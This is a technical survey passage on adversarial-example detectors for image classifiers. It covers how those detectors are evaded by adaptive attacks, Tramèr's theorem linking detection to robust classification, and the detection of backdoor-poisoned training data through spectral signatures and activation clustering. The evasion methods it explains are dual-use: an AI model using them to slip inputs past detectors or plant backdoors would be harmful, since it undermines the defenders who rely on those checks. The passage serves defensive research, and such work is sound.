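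The method makes no assumption about the shape of the feature clouds, but early features have to predict late ones accurately for clean images. That creates a conflict in the choice of layers. The first layer is nearly unaffected by the attack but is a poor basis for the prediction, while a layer close to the end makes the prediction easy but has already moved with the attack. On CIFAR-100 with DeiT, a vision transformer, the effect was large:

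| Layers used for the prediction | AUROC, PGD | AUROC, PIF (changes made in patches) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| Fifth to seventh | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| 8th, 13th and 17th | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Close to the last | 0.567 | 0.521 |

Across six networks and seven attacks, the detector's average AUROC was 0.982 on ImageNet and 0.970 on CIFAR-100. The best of seven other defences averaged 0.893 on ImageNet and 0.765 on CIFAR-100. The detector took 0.4 milliseconds per image, about a hundredth of the time feature squeezing took. Larger attacks were easier to detect, and performance dropped slightly when the pixel limit fell from 0.03 to 0.01.

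The regression trains on clean images alone, but Mumcu and Yilmaz chose the layers by comparing results against attacks, so the claim that the method needs no attack examples requires some qualification. The values 0.867 and 0.972 in the table above appear again in their main results for the same network and attacks. All seven attacks also follow the network's gradient, so the averages provide little evidence about attacks that work differently.

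### Known and unseen attacks

Ma and colleagues measured how much a detector depends on being trained on the attack it is tested on. Using CIFAR-10, they trained detectors on the one-step attack and tested them on four others. The following table compares these detectors' AUROCs with those of detectors trained and tested on the same attack. "Uncertainty" is the variation in the network's output when some of its features are switched off.

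| Attack | Density: known | Density: unseen | Uncertainty: known | Uncertainty: unseen | LID: known | LID: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps, stopping at the first error | 0.684 | 0.692 | 0.816 | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| 50 repeated steps | 0.987 | 0.897 | 0.973 | 0.027 | 0.998 | 0.916 |
| Changes to a few pixels | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.868 | 0.959 | 0.899 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.914 | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.913 | 0.989 | 0.933 |

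LID transfers fairly well, losing at most 0.08. The uncertainty detector fails completely on the 50-step attack, much as Kamoi and Kobayashi's combination with ODIN did on repeated steps. It learned from the one-step attack to flag high uncertainty, but the network's uncertainty is lower on the 50-step images than on clean ones. The AUROCs of 0.973 and 0.027 add up to 1, as they do when a score that separates the images well is read in the wrong direction.

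Drenkow and colleagues made the test harder for the LID and Mahalanobis detectors by training them without any attacked images. They replaced each detector's logistic regression with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around clean examples, and fitted it to 400 clean images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, both detectors had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57, close to chance, while the random subspaces method scored between 0.93 and 0.96.

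The two detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. The Mahalanobis detector needs to invert a covariance matrix, and 400 images are too few to make that possible with 512 features. When Drenkow and colleagues provided ten times as much clean data, this detector improved to between 0.83 and 0.89, but LID stayed between 0.50 and 0.54 for every attack except random noise. In the original LID experiments on CIFAR-10, the signal appeared only in the last few layers. The logistic regression learned from attack examples which layers to use and that high values were suspicious. The one-class version had neither piece of information. A defender who supplied both by hand, using only late layers and flagging only high values, might do better than these results suggest.

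It is often hard to know which layer to use. *Unity is strength* (2021) compared single layers of a ResNet for several detectors, including Mahalanobis and LID, and found that the best layer depended mostly on the attack. It was the last layer for DeepFool and the second or fourth for most other attacks. Lee and colleagues had often found early layers better for DeepFool, so the best layer for an attack in one experiment may not be the best for the same attack in another.

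The published figures for LID, random subspaces and layer regression are biased in the detectors' favour because all three experiments left out clean images that the network misclassified. Those images often lie between classes, where these methods are likely to give them suspicious scores, and a detector in use would have to deal with them.

### Thresholds on new clean images

Setting a threshold at a percentile of clean scores requires no Gaussian model, but the false positive rate holds only if new clean images score like those used to set the threshold. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested this for a detector based on inconsistencies between layers, by adding random noise that did not change the network's prediction. With noise of up to 8/255, a threshold set for 5% false positives gave 4.5%. With noise of up to 32/255, the same threshold gave 17.5%, or 3.5 times its target, and a threshold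 set for 1% gave 12.4%, or about 12 times its target.

*USAD* (2026) tests whether a batch of 50 new images comes from the same distribution as 100 clean reference images. For clean images under changed conditions, it used CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. The detector raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and caught every batch attacked with PGD. With the threshold raised to flag only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, the two versions of the test still caught 99.6% and 99.9% of the attacked ones. A batch provides much more evidence than one image, so these results may not extend to detectors that judge images individually.

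Kaul and colleagues tested their detector, which judges single images, on clean CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise and reported an AUROC of 0.99. Noise may be an easier test than compression. In the deepfake study, JPEG compression of a clean picture, at all three quality levels tested, changed the eight networks' outputs in a more attack-like way than adding noise did.

A defender who expects compressed photographs can include them among the clean images used to set the threshold. This works only if attacked images still score higher than compressed ones. In the deepfake study, attacked images did not score higher on the single-layer Mahalanobis scores, so a threshold high enough to accept most of the compressed frames would have let nearly every attack through.

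## Can an attacker who knows the detector evade it?

Most of the attacks in the last two sections were designed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows a detector is also in use can look for an image that fools both. Researchers have tested many detectors this way since 2017, and most of the detectors failed.

### One more constraint

A standard attack searches for a small change to an image that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Most of the detectors described so far compute a differentiable score from the same image, so an attacker with a copy of the detector can calculate how each pixel affects the score. The attacker can then add a condition to the search that the score stay below the threshold. A high detection rate on fixed attacks that ignore the score doesn't show that every image that fools the classifier has a high score.

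A linear approximation gives an idea of how much the extra condition costs. Suppose a small change $\eta$ to the pixels shifts the classifier's output by $g^\top\eta$ and the detector's score by $s^\top\eta$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $g$ and $s$. If the attacker must leave the detector's score unchanged, the shortest change with the same effect on the classifier is longer by a factor of

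$$\frac{1}{\sin\theta}$$

If the direction that fools the classifier is 30 degrees from the direction that raises the detector's score, an attacker who wants to leave the score unchanged has to make a change twice as long as one that only fools the classifier. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. At that angle, the change has to be only 0.02% longer. Evading a detector therefore takes a much larger change only if the changes that fool the classifier are nearly the same as those that raise the score.

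Detectors that work in feature space can also be evaded because very different images can have the same features. A network that turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features has at least 2,560 directions in which a small change to the pixels barely affects the features. Any detector that uses only those features gives the same score to two images that share them. Shafahi and colleagues made a dog picture with nearly the features of a fish. They built it as a poison, but a classifier that received it as a test image would probably call it a fish, and a detector using that layer would score it like an ordinary fish. With the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, moving an image's features to the mean of the wrong class helps the attacker both fool the classifier and evade the detector. If the detector uses several layers, the attacker has to match the features in each of them.

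### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including detectors by Metzen and colleagues, Hendrycks and Gimpel, Li and Li, and Feinman and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. The first doesn't know that the detector exists. The second knows everything about it, including its weights. The third knows how the defender trained it but has neither the finished detector nor its exact training data.

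Because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had expected, even against an attacker unaware of them. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data sets. All of these attacks aimed for a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error.

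Two of the detectors, by Grosse and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues, learned from labelled attacks. Grosse and colleagues added an "adversarial" class to the classifier, while Gong and colleagues trained a separate network. On MNIST, the detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of Carlini–Wagner images when the attack ignored the detector. When the attack took the detector into account, it succeeded every time. The average length of the change to the image rose from 2.05 to 2.26 (10%) for one detector and to 2.31 (13%) for the other. In the linear approximation above, a 10% increase corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees. On CIFAR-10 the increase was less than 5%, and even when the attack ignored them, these detectors needed a 40% false positive rate to catch 70% of the attacked images.

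Both detectors relied on the assumption that adversarial images share some property that natural images lack. They had learned to recognise a side effect of the attacks in their training data, but the attacks could succeed without producing it.

Carlini and Wagner also found that the result depends heavily on how the attacker combines the two goals. The most obvious way often made a detector look much more robust than it was. If a detector survives an adaptive attack, the attack may therefore have been weak, and a defender can't easily tell whether it was.

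Later studies found the same problem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reported that the LID detector misses adversarial images that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence, even when the attack ignores the detector. Such an image probably lies among ordinary images of the wrong class, which would give it an ordinary LID score. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues (2021) suggested that such tests fail partly because an attack that tries to fool both the classifier and the detector often goes further than it needs to on one and neglects the other. With an attack that avoids this, they reduced the accuracy of four classifiers protected by detectors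 to 0%, and the detectors caught none of the images.

### Large changes that keep the label

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested the Mahalanobis detector on images that reverse the usual attack. The images are changed so much that people can no longer tell what they show, but the classifier still gives the original, correct label. The danger is that a system remains confident about a picture that looks like coloured noise. In a pilot, five participants recognised 85% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 9% of strongly altered ones, while the classifier was right about all of them.

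On ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 100% of these images at a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean ones. It also flagged 98% of ordinary PGD images and 70% of house-number photographs from SVHN. Two detectors based on the network's output scores flagged none of the altered images, because the network was as confident about them as about clean images.

Borji then made the attack take the Mahalanobis distance into account. Detection fell from 100% to 0%, while at least 99% of the images kept their label and the changes were as large as before. A second detector, fitted to different clean images, also caught none of the attack images, so the attacker only needed to know what kind of detector was in use. Evasion made the attack worse only when it put far more weight on the distance than it needed to.

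The detector relied on unnatural-looking images also having unnatural features. Borji's attack also cut the detection rate to 0% for every variant that gave each class its own covariance or used another layer. One variant that had seemed robust wrongly flagged 77% of new clean images, because its threshold had been set on the same clean images used to estimate its covariance. On a small vision transformer, the standard detector caught only 43–50% of the altered images even when the attack did not try to evade it.

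These results are weaker evidence about ordinary adversarial examples than they appear, because evasion should be easier under the conditions of Borji's attack. An ordinary attacker has to move an image into another class with a small change, while Borji's attack had a minimum size for the change and no maximum. It also started from a clean image that already had the right label and a normal distance, and only had to preserve both. The evidence that detectors fail on small changes that alter the label comes from the earlier studies.

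### Turning a detector into a classifier

Each of those studies had to find an attack on the particular detector it tested. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to judge claims about a detector's robustness before anyone has found an attack. It proves that a detector that withstands all changes up to size $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that withstands all changes up to $\epsilon/2$.

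Here, a detector is a classifier that can reject an image instead of labelling it. It is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. A detector that rejects every image is not robust, because it doesn't label $x$.

Now suppose an attacker changes $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ and produces $\hat x$. The new classifier, which has no option to reject, works as follows:

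1. It runs the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier outputs the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of that image.

If the detector accepts $\hat x$ in the first step, the label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. In the second step the search always finds something, since $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

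$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\frac\epsilon2+\frac\epsilon2=\epsilon$$

The detector is robust at that distance and has accepted $x'$, so its label for $x'$ is correct too.

The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. However, it can correct only one error, by choosing the nearer valid message.

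Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, a detector can reject any image if the classifier gives a different label to some image within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If this detector accepted an attacked image with the wrong label, everything within $\epsilon/2$ of that image would also have the wrong label, including the point halfway back to the clean image, which the robust classifier should label correctly. The theorem is stated for every measure of distance, but the proof requires this halfway point to exist, which is true for the usual pixel distances but not for all others. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so it can be much less accurate on clean data than the classifier.

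The theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier because of the search in the second step. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to four brightness levels either way, there are $9^{3072}$ images to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Faster search methods aren't guaranteed to find an accepted image, because a neural network's output is an irregular function of the pixels.

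Tramèr's construction limits what a detector can credibly claim, because it turns a finished detector into a slow but robust classifier without further training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data, more than a lack of computing power, seems to limit today's robust classifiers. For example, they can already learn to resist every attack on their CIFAR-10 training images, but resisting attacks on new images remains difficult. If that is right, even a slow classifier would be a breakthrough if it were far more robust than any existing one. A detector with very strong results therefore either implies such a breakthrough or isn't as good as it looks. This argument is plausible but unproven, because nobody has shown that enormous computation at test time couldn't help.

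### What fourteen detectors were claiming

To apply this test, Tramèr converted the published results of 14 detectors into robust accuracy, the share of images on which a detector is robust. This share is at least

$$1-(\text{FPR}+\text{FNR}+\text{classification error})$$

where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of attacked images that the detector misses. The bound is cautious, because one image can count towards more than one kind of error. For 12 of the 14 detectors, it still implied a classifier more robust than the best one known at the time. Five of the 12 come from papers that earlier sections discussed:

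| Detector | Data | Size of change $\epsilon$ | Implied robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |
| *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* | CIFAR-10 | total length 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | total length 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel | at least 76% | 30% |
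| *Feature Squeezing* | ImageNet | total length 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. A paper that claims only that its detector catches the tested attacks does not contradict the theorem. The table shows that such results are far from being evidence of security.

One detector's results looked too good to be true, even though it had been tested against an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, with changes of total length up to 4, it had a false positive rate of 20%, a false negative rate of at most 19% and a classification error of 5%, so its robust accuracy was at least 56%. The best classifier had a robust accuracy of 10% at half that distance. On MNIST, the same paper allowed changes longer than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore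 often replace a 3 with a genuine image of a 5, which no detector could identify as adversarial. The paper's adaptive attack must have been far from the strongest possible.

The theorem still allows a detector to withstand changes twice as large as a classifier can. It doesn't cover attacks whose size isn't a proper distance, such as stickers, which people usually measure by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover. That measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who don't know enough to find the worst case, and several replies to the adaptive studies depend on the attacker being limited in this way.

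### Randomness and secrecy

A defender can try to make the detector's score hard to optimise. Rounding, JPEG compression and decision trees give an attacker no useful gradient, and a detector that makes random choices gives a different score each time. This stops the most direct search, but an attacker can often use a smooth approximation or the detector's average behaviour, and some attacks, like the Square attack in an earlier section, use no gradients at all. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated used randomness. Borji put JPEG compression and random resizing in front of the classifier, as defences rather than detectors, and the attack still succeeded on 99% and 100% of images.

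Randomness also gives an attacker several chances if the system allows retries. An image that passes a randomised check 30% of the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. However, the failed attempts would raise alarms, and a defender could use these to block the sender. Tramèr's theorem extends to randomised detectors, but whether randomness can make a classifier more robust is still an open question. Tramèr adds that randomised defences are notoriously hard to evaluate.

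An attacker can evade a detector without having access to it. This weakens another reply, also raised by Metzen and colleagues, that real attackers rarely have such access. Carlini and Wagner's attacker with limited knowledge trained a substitute detector on similar data and attacked that. Images that fooled the substitute often fooled the real detector too, so this attacker also defeated the detectors. Borji's second detector failed in the same way, although the attack was made without access to it.

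Hiding the classifier may protect more than hiding the detector. When Borji tested the altered images on a different network, it assigned the original label to 23–50% of them on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. But these images depend unusually closely on the network used to produce them. Ordinary adversarial examples often fool other networks too, so a defender shouldn't expect hiding the classifier to protect as well against those.

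A secret key also limits where Tramèr's theorem applies. The proof requires that no image within $\epsilon$ of the clean one be accepted with a wrong label. With a secret key, a detector can work well even if such images exist, as long as the attacker can't find them. The exhaustive search in the second step could still find one and output the wrong label, so the detector need not imply a robust classifier. If the key leaks, the argument applies again.

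### Detection with a guarantee

Some detectors come with a proof that no attack up to a given size can get past them. Such a detector can be built from a certified classifier, which can prove for some images that no small change will alter its answer. The detector accepts an image only if this proof succeeds. Tramèr compared the best certified results on CIFAR-10. A classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. The detector therefore tolerated twice the change at nearly the same accuracy, as the theorem would suggest. These guarantees hold against any attacker who stays within the limit, but they cover fewer than half of the images.

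Kaul and colleagues, whose detector did well against the fixed attacks in an earlier section, also claim a guarantee. Their method compares the network's features with a rounded copy of the image. It scales each pixel value to a whole number, then rounds it up or down to a prime depending on a secret bit for that pixel. With two digits, for example, 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41. An attack is supposed to move the image far in feature space, while the rounding removes much of the change to the pixels.

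The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours in both spaces, $z_i$ among the features and $p_j$ among the rounded images, and compares the two groups by the Gromov–Wasserstein distance:

$$\mathrm{GW}^2=\min_\pi\sum_{i,i',j,j'}\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{i'j'}\bigl(d(z_i,z_{i'})-d(p_j,p_{j'})\bigr)^2$$

The weights $\pi_{ij}$ match members of one group with members of the other. The formula uses only distances within each group, so it can compare groups from different spaces. Its value is zero if some matching makes all the distances agree. A support vector machine makes the final decision from six numbers of this general kind, three for the nearest neighbours and three for a fixed set of cluster centres.

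The main theorem states that, with high probability, the scores of a clean image and its attacked copy differ by at least

$$\tau=\Omega(d\sigma^2\epsilon^2)-O(R^2)$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, $R$ is the radius of the clean neighbourhood among the rounded images, and $\Omega$ and $O$ hide constant factors. If this held, larger attacks on larger images would be easier to detect. The constant $\sigma$ comes from an assumption about how far an attack moves the features $h(x)$:

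$$\mathbb E\,\|h(x+\eta)-h(x)\|^2\le d\sigma^2\epsilon^2$$

The assumption sets an upper limit on how far the attack moves the features, but a guarantee of detection needs a lower limit. An attack that hardly moves the features satisfies the assumption. The assumption also still holds if $\sigma$ is replaced by any larger value, and the theorem would then give a larger gap for the same network and attack.

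The proof has the same trouble with direction. It relies on a gap between the nearer and farther neighbours of the attacked image, $\gamma$. For an attack that changes the label, the appendix gives

$$\gamma\ge\max\left(0,\ \Delta-2\left(\frac{\sqrt d\,\sigma\epsilon}{\sqrt{\delta}}+1\right)\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the corresponding gap for the clean image and $\delta$ is a small allowed probability of failure. The right-hand side shrinks as $\epsilon$ grows and eventually reaches zero. The paper then substitutes this bound into another one and concludes that the difference in scores grows with $\epsilon^2$, which doesn't follow.

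The supporting bounds also assume that the attack leaves the image's nearest neighbours unchanged in both the feature space and the rounded one. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance depends only on those neighbours, so if neither group changes, the gap between the clean and attacked images' scores is zero. The proof therefore excludes the case in which the method is supposed to work, where an attack gives the image new neighbours in feature space.

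The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee detection, and the evidence that the method works comes from its experiments. The theory also covers only the nearest neighbours, not the cluster centres, and detectors that used just one of these two parts were only 65–83% accurate.

Tramèr's test gives reason for caution about the results on fixed attacks. The detector's accuracy on PGD was 97.8%, so its false positive and false negative rates add up to 4.4% if half the test images were attacked. Assuming a classification error of 5%, the implied robust accuracy is about 91%. Kaul and colleagues list PGD limits of 4/255 and 8/255, and at half those sizes the best classifiers in Tramèr's comparison had robust accuracies of only 85% and 79%. Fixed attacks are therefore probably far from the worst case here too.

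Kaul and colleagues ran an adaptive test in which the attacker knew the method but not the secret bits that make up its key. Detection fell to 84–90% on three data sets of small images. That is much better than the results for the detectors of 2017, but the attacker had less information. The probabilities in their theory treat the image as fixed and the key as random, so they don't apply to an attacker who has learned the key and can choose the image to suit it.

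It is also unclear how much the key hides from an attacker. With four digits, a resolution that the paper uses as an example, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart. The pixel values under two different keys therefore differ by at most 0.0036, less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image. The nearest training images would usually be the same under both keys, so an attacker could learn a lot about the score without the key. If the detector used this resolution, the 84–90% may mostly reflect how hard the score is to optimise, and a better attack could lower it. Coarser rounding would make the key matter more. Repeating the test with an attacker who has the key would show how much of the detection depends on keeping it secret.

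## How do poisoned training images show up in the covariance of features?

A defender cleaning a training set usually has no trusted images, so any class mean or covariance they compute may include poisoned images. But if the poisoned images in a class have a different average from the clean ones, they add variance to the class in one direction, and a detector can look for that direction without knowing which images are poisoned.

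### Why training amplifies the trigger

Suppose an attacker changes one pixel in some pictures of planes, labels them "bird" and adds them to the training set. The set still contains thousands of unmarked planes labelled "plane". To fit both groups, the network must score a marked plane higher for "bird" than for "plane", even though the mark is a single pixel.

The last layer is linear, so the size of the required change is easy to work out. If an unmarked plane scores $m$ points higher for "plane" than for "bird", the pixel has to shift the features by a vector $s$ with

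$$(w_{\text{bird}}-w_{\text{plane}})^\top s>m$$

where $w_{\text{bird}}$ and $w_{\text{plane}}$ are the last layer's weights for the two classes. The shift must therefore have a length of at least $m/\|w_{\text{bird}}-w_{\text{plane}}\|$. A more confident network needs a larger shift, however small the trigger is in the image.

This explains why marked planes move away from other planes, but the detector needs them to be far from birds. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) suggest why they might be in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The network classifies real birds as birds from their bird features, but it classifies marked planes as birds from their plane features together with the trigger. Since the network still has to tell ordinary planes from birds, the plane features should keep the marked planes apart from the birds. In one of their experiments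 with handwritten digits, poisoned images lay close to clean images of the digits they really showed.

However, the training loss doesn't require this, and the complete collapse described in the first section would place the features of the marked planes among those of the birds.

### The covariance of a mixed class

Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the fraction of a class's images that are poisoned. The clean images have mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, the poisoned ones have $\mu_1$ and $\Sigma_1$, and $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$. The mean of the whole class is

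$$\mu=(1-\varepsilon)\mu_0+\varepsilon\mu_1=\mu_0+\varepsilon\delta$$

The clean mean is therefore $-\varepsilon\delta$ away from the class mean, and the poisoned mean is $(1-\varepsilon)\delta$ away. Measuring a group's spread around a point other than its own mean adds the outer product of the offset with itself, so the class covariance is

$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\bigl(\Sigma_0+\varepsilon^2\delta\delta^\top\bigr)+\varepsilon\bigl(\Sigma_1+(1-\varepsilon)^2\delta\delta^\top\bigr)$$

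The two coefficients of $\delta\delta^\top$ add up to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\bigl[\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\bigr]$, and the bracket equals 1. This leaves

$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_0+\varepsilon\Sigma_1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta\delta^\top$$

The last term adds variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\delta\|^2$ along the line between the two means and none perpendicular to it. This variance grows with the square of the distance between the means. When $\varepsilon$ is small, it is roughly proportional to the amount of poison, so an attacker who halves the number of poisoned images roughly halves it.

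In the first section's cat example, this term was too small to move the direction of greatest variance far from the clean cats' long axis. Two of the six pictures were poisoned and $\delta$ was (1.5, −0.5), so the term added at most 0.56 to the variance in any direction, while the clean cats already had a variance of about 4.3 along their long axis.

### The spectral signature algorithm

Tran and colleagues call the trace that poison leaves in the covariance a spectral signature. Their algorithm needs the suspect training set, an untrained network and an upper bound on the number of poisoned images in a class. It works as follows:

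1. Train the network on the whole suspect set.
2. For one class, compute the feature vector $h(x_i)$ of each image and the average $\bar h$ of these vectors.
3. Subtract $\bar h$ from every feature vector and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $M$.
4. Find the top right singular vector of $M$, which is the unit vector $v$ that makes $Mv$ longest. Since $M^\top M/n$ is the covariance of the $n$ images in the class, $v$ is also the direction in which the class varies most.
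5. Give each image the score $\tau_i=\bigl((h(x_i)-\bar h)^\top v\bigr)^2$. Squaring is necessary because the poison could be on either side of the average.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the upper bound.
7. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

The algorithm doesn't need to know which class the attacker chose, but it removes many clean images as a result. With a bound of 250 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of these 3,750 are clean if only one class is poisoned. Accuracy on clean test images still hardly changed.

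How well spectral signatures work can depend heavily on the settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested the method on models that process computer code instead of images. They varied the number of singular vectors, the share of examples removed and the network that supplied the features. Other settings beat the usual ones in two thirds of their attack scenarios. In one scenario with 5% poison, the trigger still worked every time with the usual settings, but only 4.3% of the time with better ones. The share of poison removed was also a weak guide to how often the trigger worked after retraining, so a defender who tunes the settings on that share alone may choose poor ones.

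### When separation is guaranteed

Tran and colleagues prove a lemma about when the top direction separates the two groups. Suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned images have variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The lemma guarantees separation if

$$\|\delta\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Clean and poisoned images are separated if, for some threshold on the distance from the class mean along $v$, less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean images are beyond it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones are within it. Their means have to be about 11σ apart if 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 24σ apart if 1% is.

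When 5% of the class is poisoned, a squared distance of $120\sigma^2$ between the clean and poisoned means adds a variance of $0.0475\times120\sigma^2=5.7\sigma^2$ along $\delta$, so the variance along the top direction $v$ must be at least that large. The spread within the two groups can account for at most $\sigma^2$ of it. The remaining $4.7\sigma^2$ must come from the difference between the means, so they are at least 9.9σ apart along $v$. The class mean is then 0.5σ from the clean mean and 9.4σ from the poisoned one, so a threshold 5σ from the class mean leaves a margin of about 4.5σ for each group. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 5% of any distribution lies more than 4.47 standard deviations from its mean.

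The lemma is very conservative because it doesn't assume that the features are Gaussian. In a Gaussian distribution, fewer than 1 in 100,000 values lie that far from the mean. A version for finite samples requires a larger distance, 14σ at 5%, and a number of images that grows slightly faster than the number of features.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, suppose 5% of the images are poisoned and both groups are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Then only the difference between the means makes the features vary more in one direction than another, so with enough images $v$ points along $\delta$, no matter how short $\delta$ is. If the means are 6σ apart, a threshold can catch 99.9% of the poisoned images while flagging fewer than 1% of the clean ones, although the lemma would require them to be 11σ apart.

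### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested 18 attacks on a ResNet, using triggers in the shape of a single pixel, an X or an L. They took the features from a layer near the end of the network. With 500 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 clean ones, the algorithm left at most 7 poisoned images in any attack. With 250, it removed all of them in half the attacks and left 57 in the worst case. After retraining, the share of triggered images that the network assigned to the target class was within 1.5 percentage points of the share for a network trained only on clean images, even when 57 poisoned images remained.

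The poison also raised the top singular value. Adding poisoned planes to the clean birds raised it from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second singular value rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. For cats poisoned with cars, the top value rose from 1,017 to 1,884.

The mixture formula explains the jump. The figures are consistent with 500 added planes, which make up 1/11 of the class. Adding them moved the class mean by 6.19. This shift equals $\varepsilon\|\delta\|$, so the clean and poisoned means were about 68 apart, and the term $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\delta\|^2$ is therefore about 384. The largest variance among the clean birds was $1{,}194^2/5{,}000$, or 285, so the direction of the planes became the one with the most variance.

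The lemma is also cautious. A variance of 285 means that σ is about 17, so the means were only 4σ apart, half of the 8σ that the lemma requires for this fraction of poison. Yet the algorithm left at most 7 of 500 poisoned images in every attack on the bird class. With 250 planes at the same distance, the term would have been only about 211, and the top direction would have been much less clearly the poisoned one. In the attack on birds where 7 of 500 poisoned images remained, 57 remained when only 250 were added.

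The algorithm failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to raw pixels, even after they turned off the random flips and shifts used in training. A one-pixel trigger changes three colour values by at most 1 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 1/11 of the images are poisoned, the trigger adds a variance of at most 0.25. If the brightness of the photographs has a standard deviation of 0.1, this alone produces a variance of about 31 in the direction where all 3,072 values rise together. In the network's features, neither the length of the feature vector nor its position along a random direction separated poisoned images from clean ones well, so the choice of direction matters too.

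### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, divides each class into two groups instead of finding one direction. It first reduces the features from the last hidden layer to ten numbers per image with independent component analysis, which finds components that vary as independently of each other as possible. It then applies two-means clustering, which starts with two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing.

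Two-means splits every class in two, including clean ones, so the defender still has to find out which classes are infected. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- **Reclassification.** Train a new network without one of the clusters and use it to classify the images left out. If they were clean, it should mostly give them their original label. If they were poisoned, it should mostly recognise what they really show. The score is the number of images that get their original label divided by the number that get the most common other label, and a score below 1 indicates poison.
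- **Relative size.** If at most 15% of a class can be poisoned, a cluster with less than 15% of the images is suspicious. A clean class should split more evenly.
- **Silhouette.** If an image's average distance is $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the other, its silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. A high average means that the class really does consist of two groups.

Reclassification worked best. Across ten classes from handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5. Reclassification also takes the most computation, because it requires another round of training. It may not catch clean-label poisons, because their labels match what the images show.

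The tests that needed less computation distinguished poisoned classes from clean ones less clearly. Clustering split a class of warning signs in which 30% of the images were poisoned into groups of 29% and 71%, but it also split two clean classes of digits 30% to 70%. Two poisoned classes had silhouette scores of 0.09 and 0.10, no higher than those of some clean classes.

When the poison made up 10% of each MNIST class, the clustering separated it from the clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%. Accuracy on traffic signs was 100%, but that was a fairly easy test because the backdoor only worked when the poison made up more than 10% of the target class.

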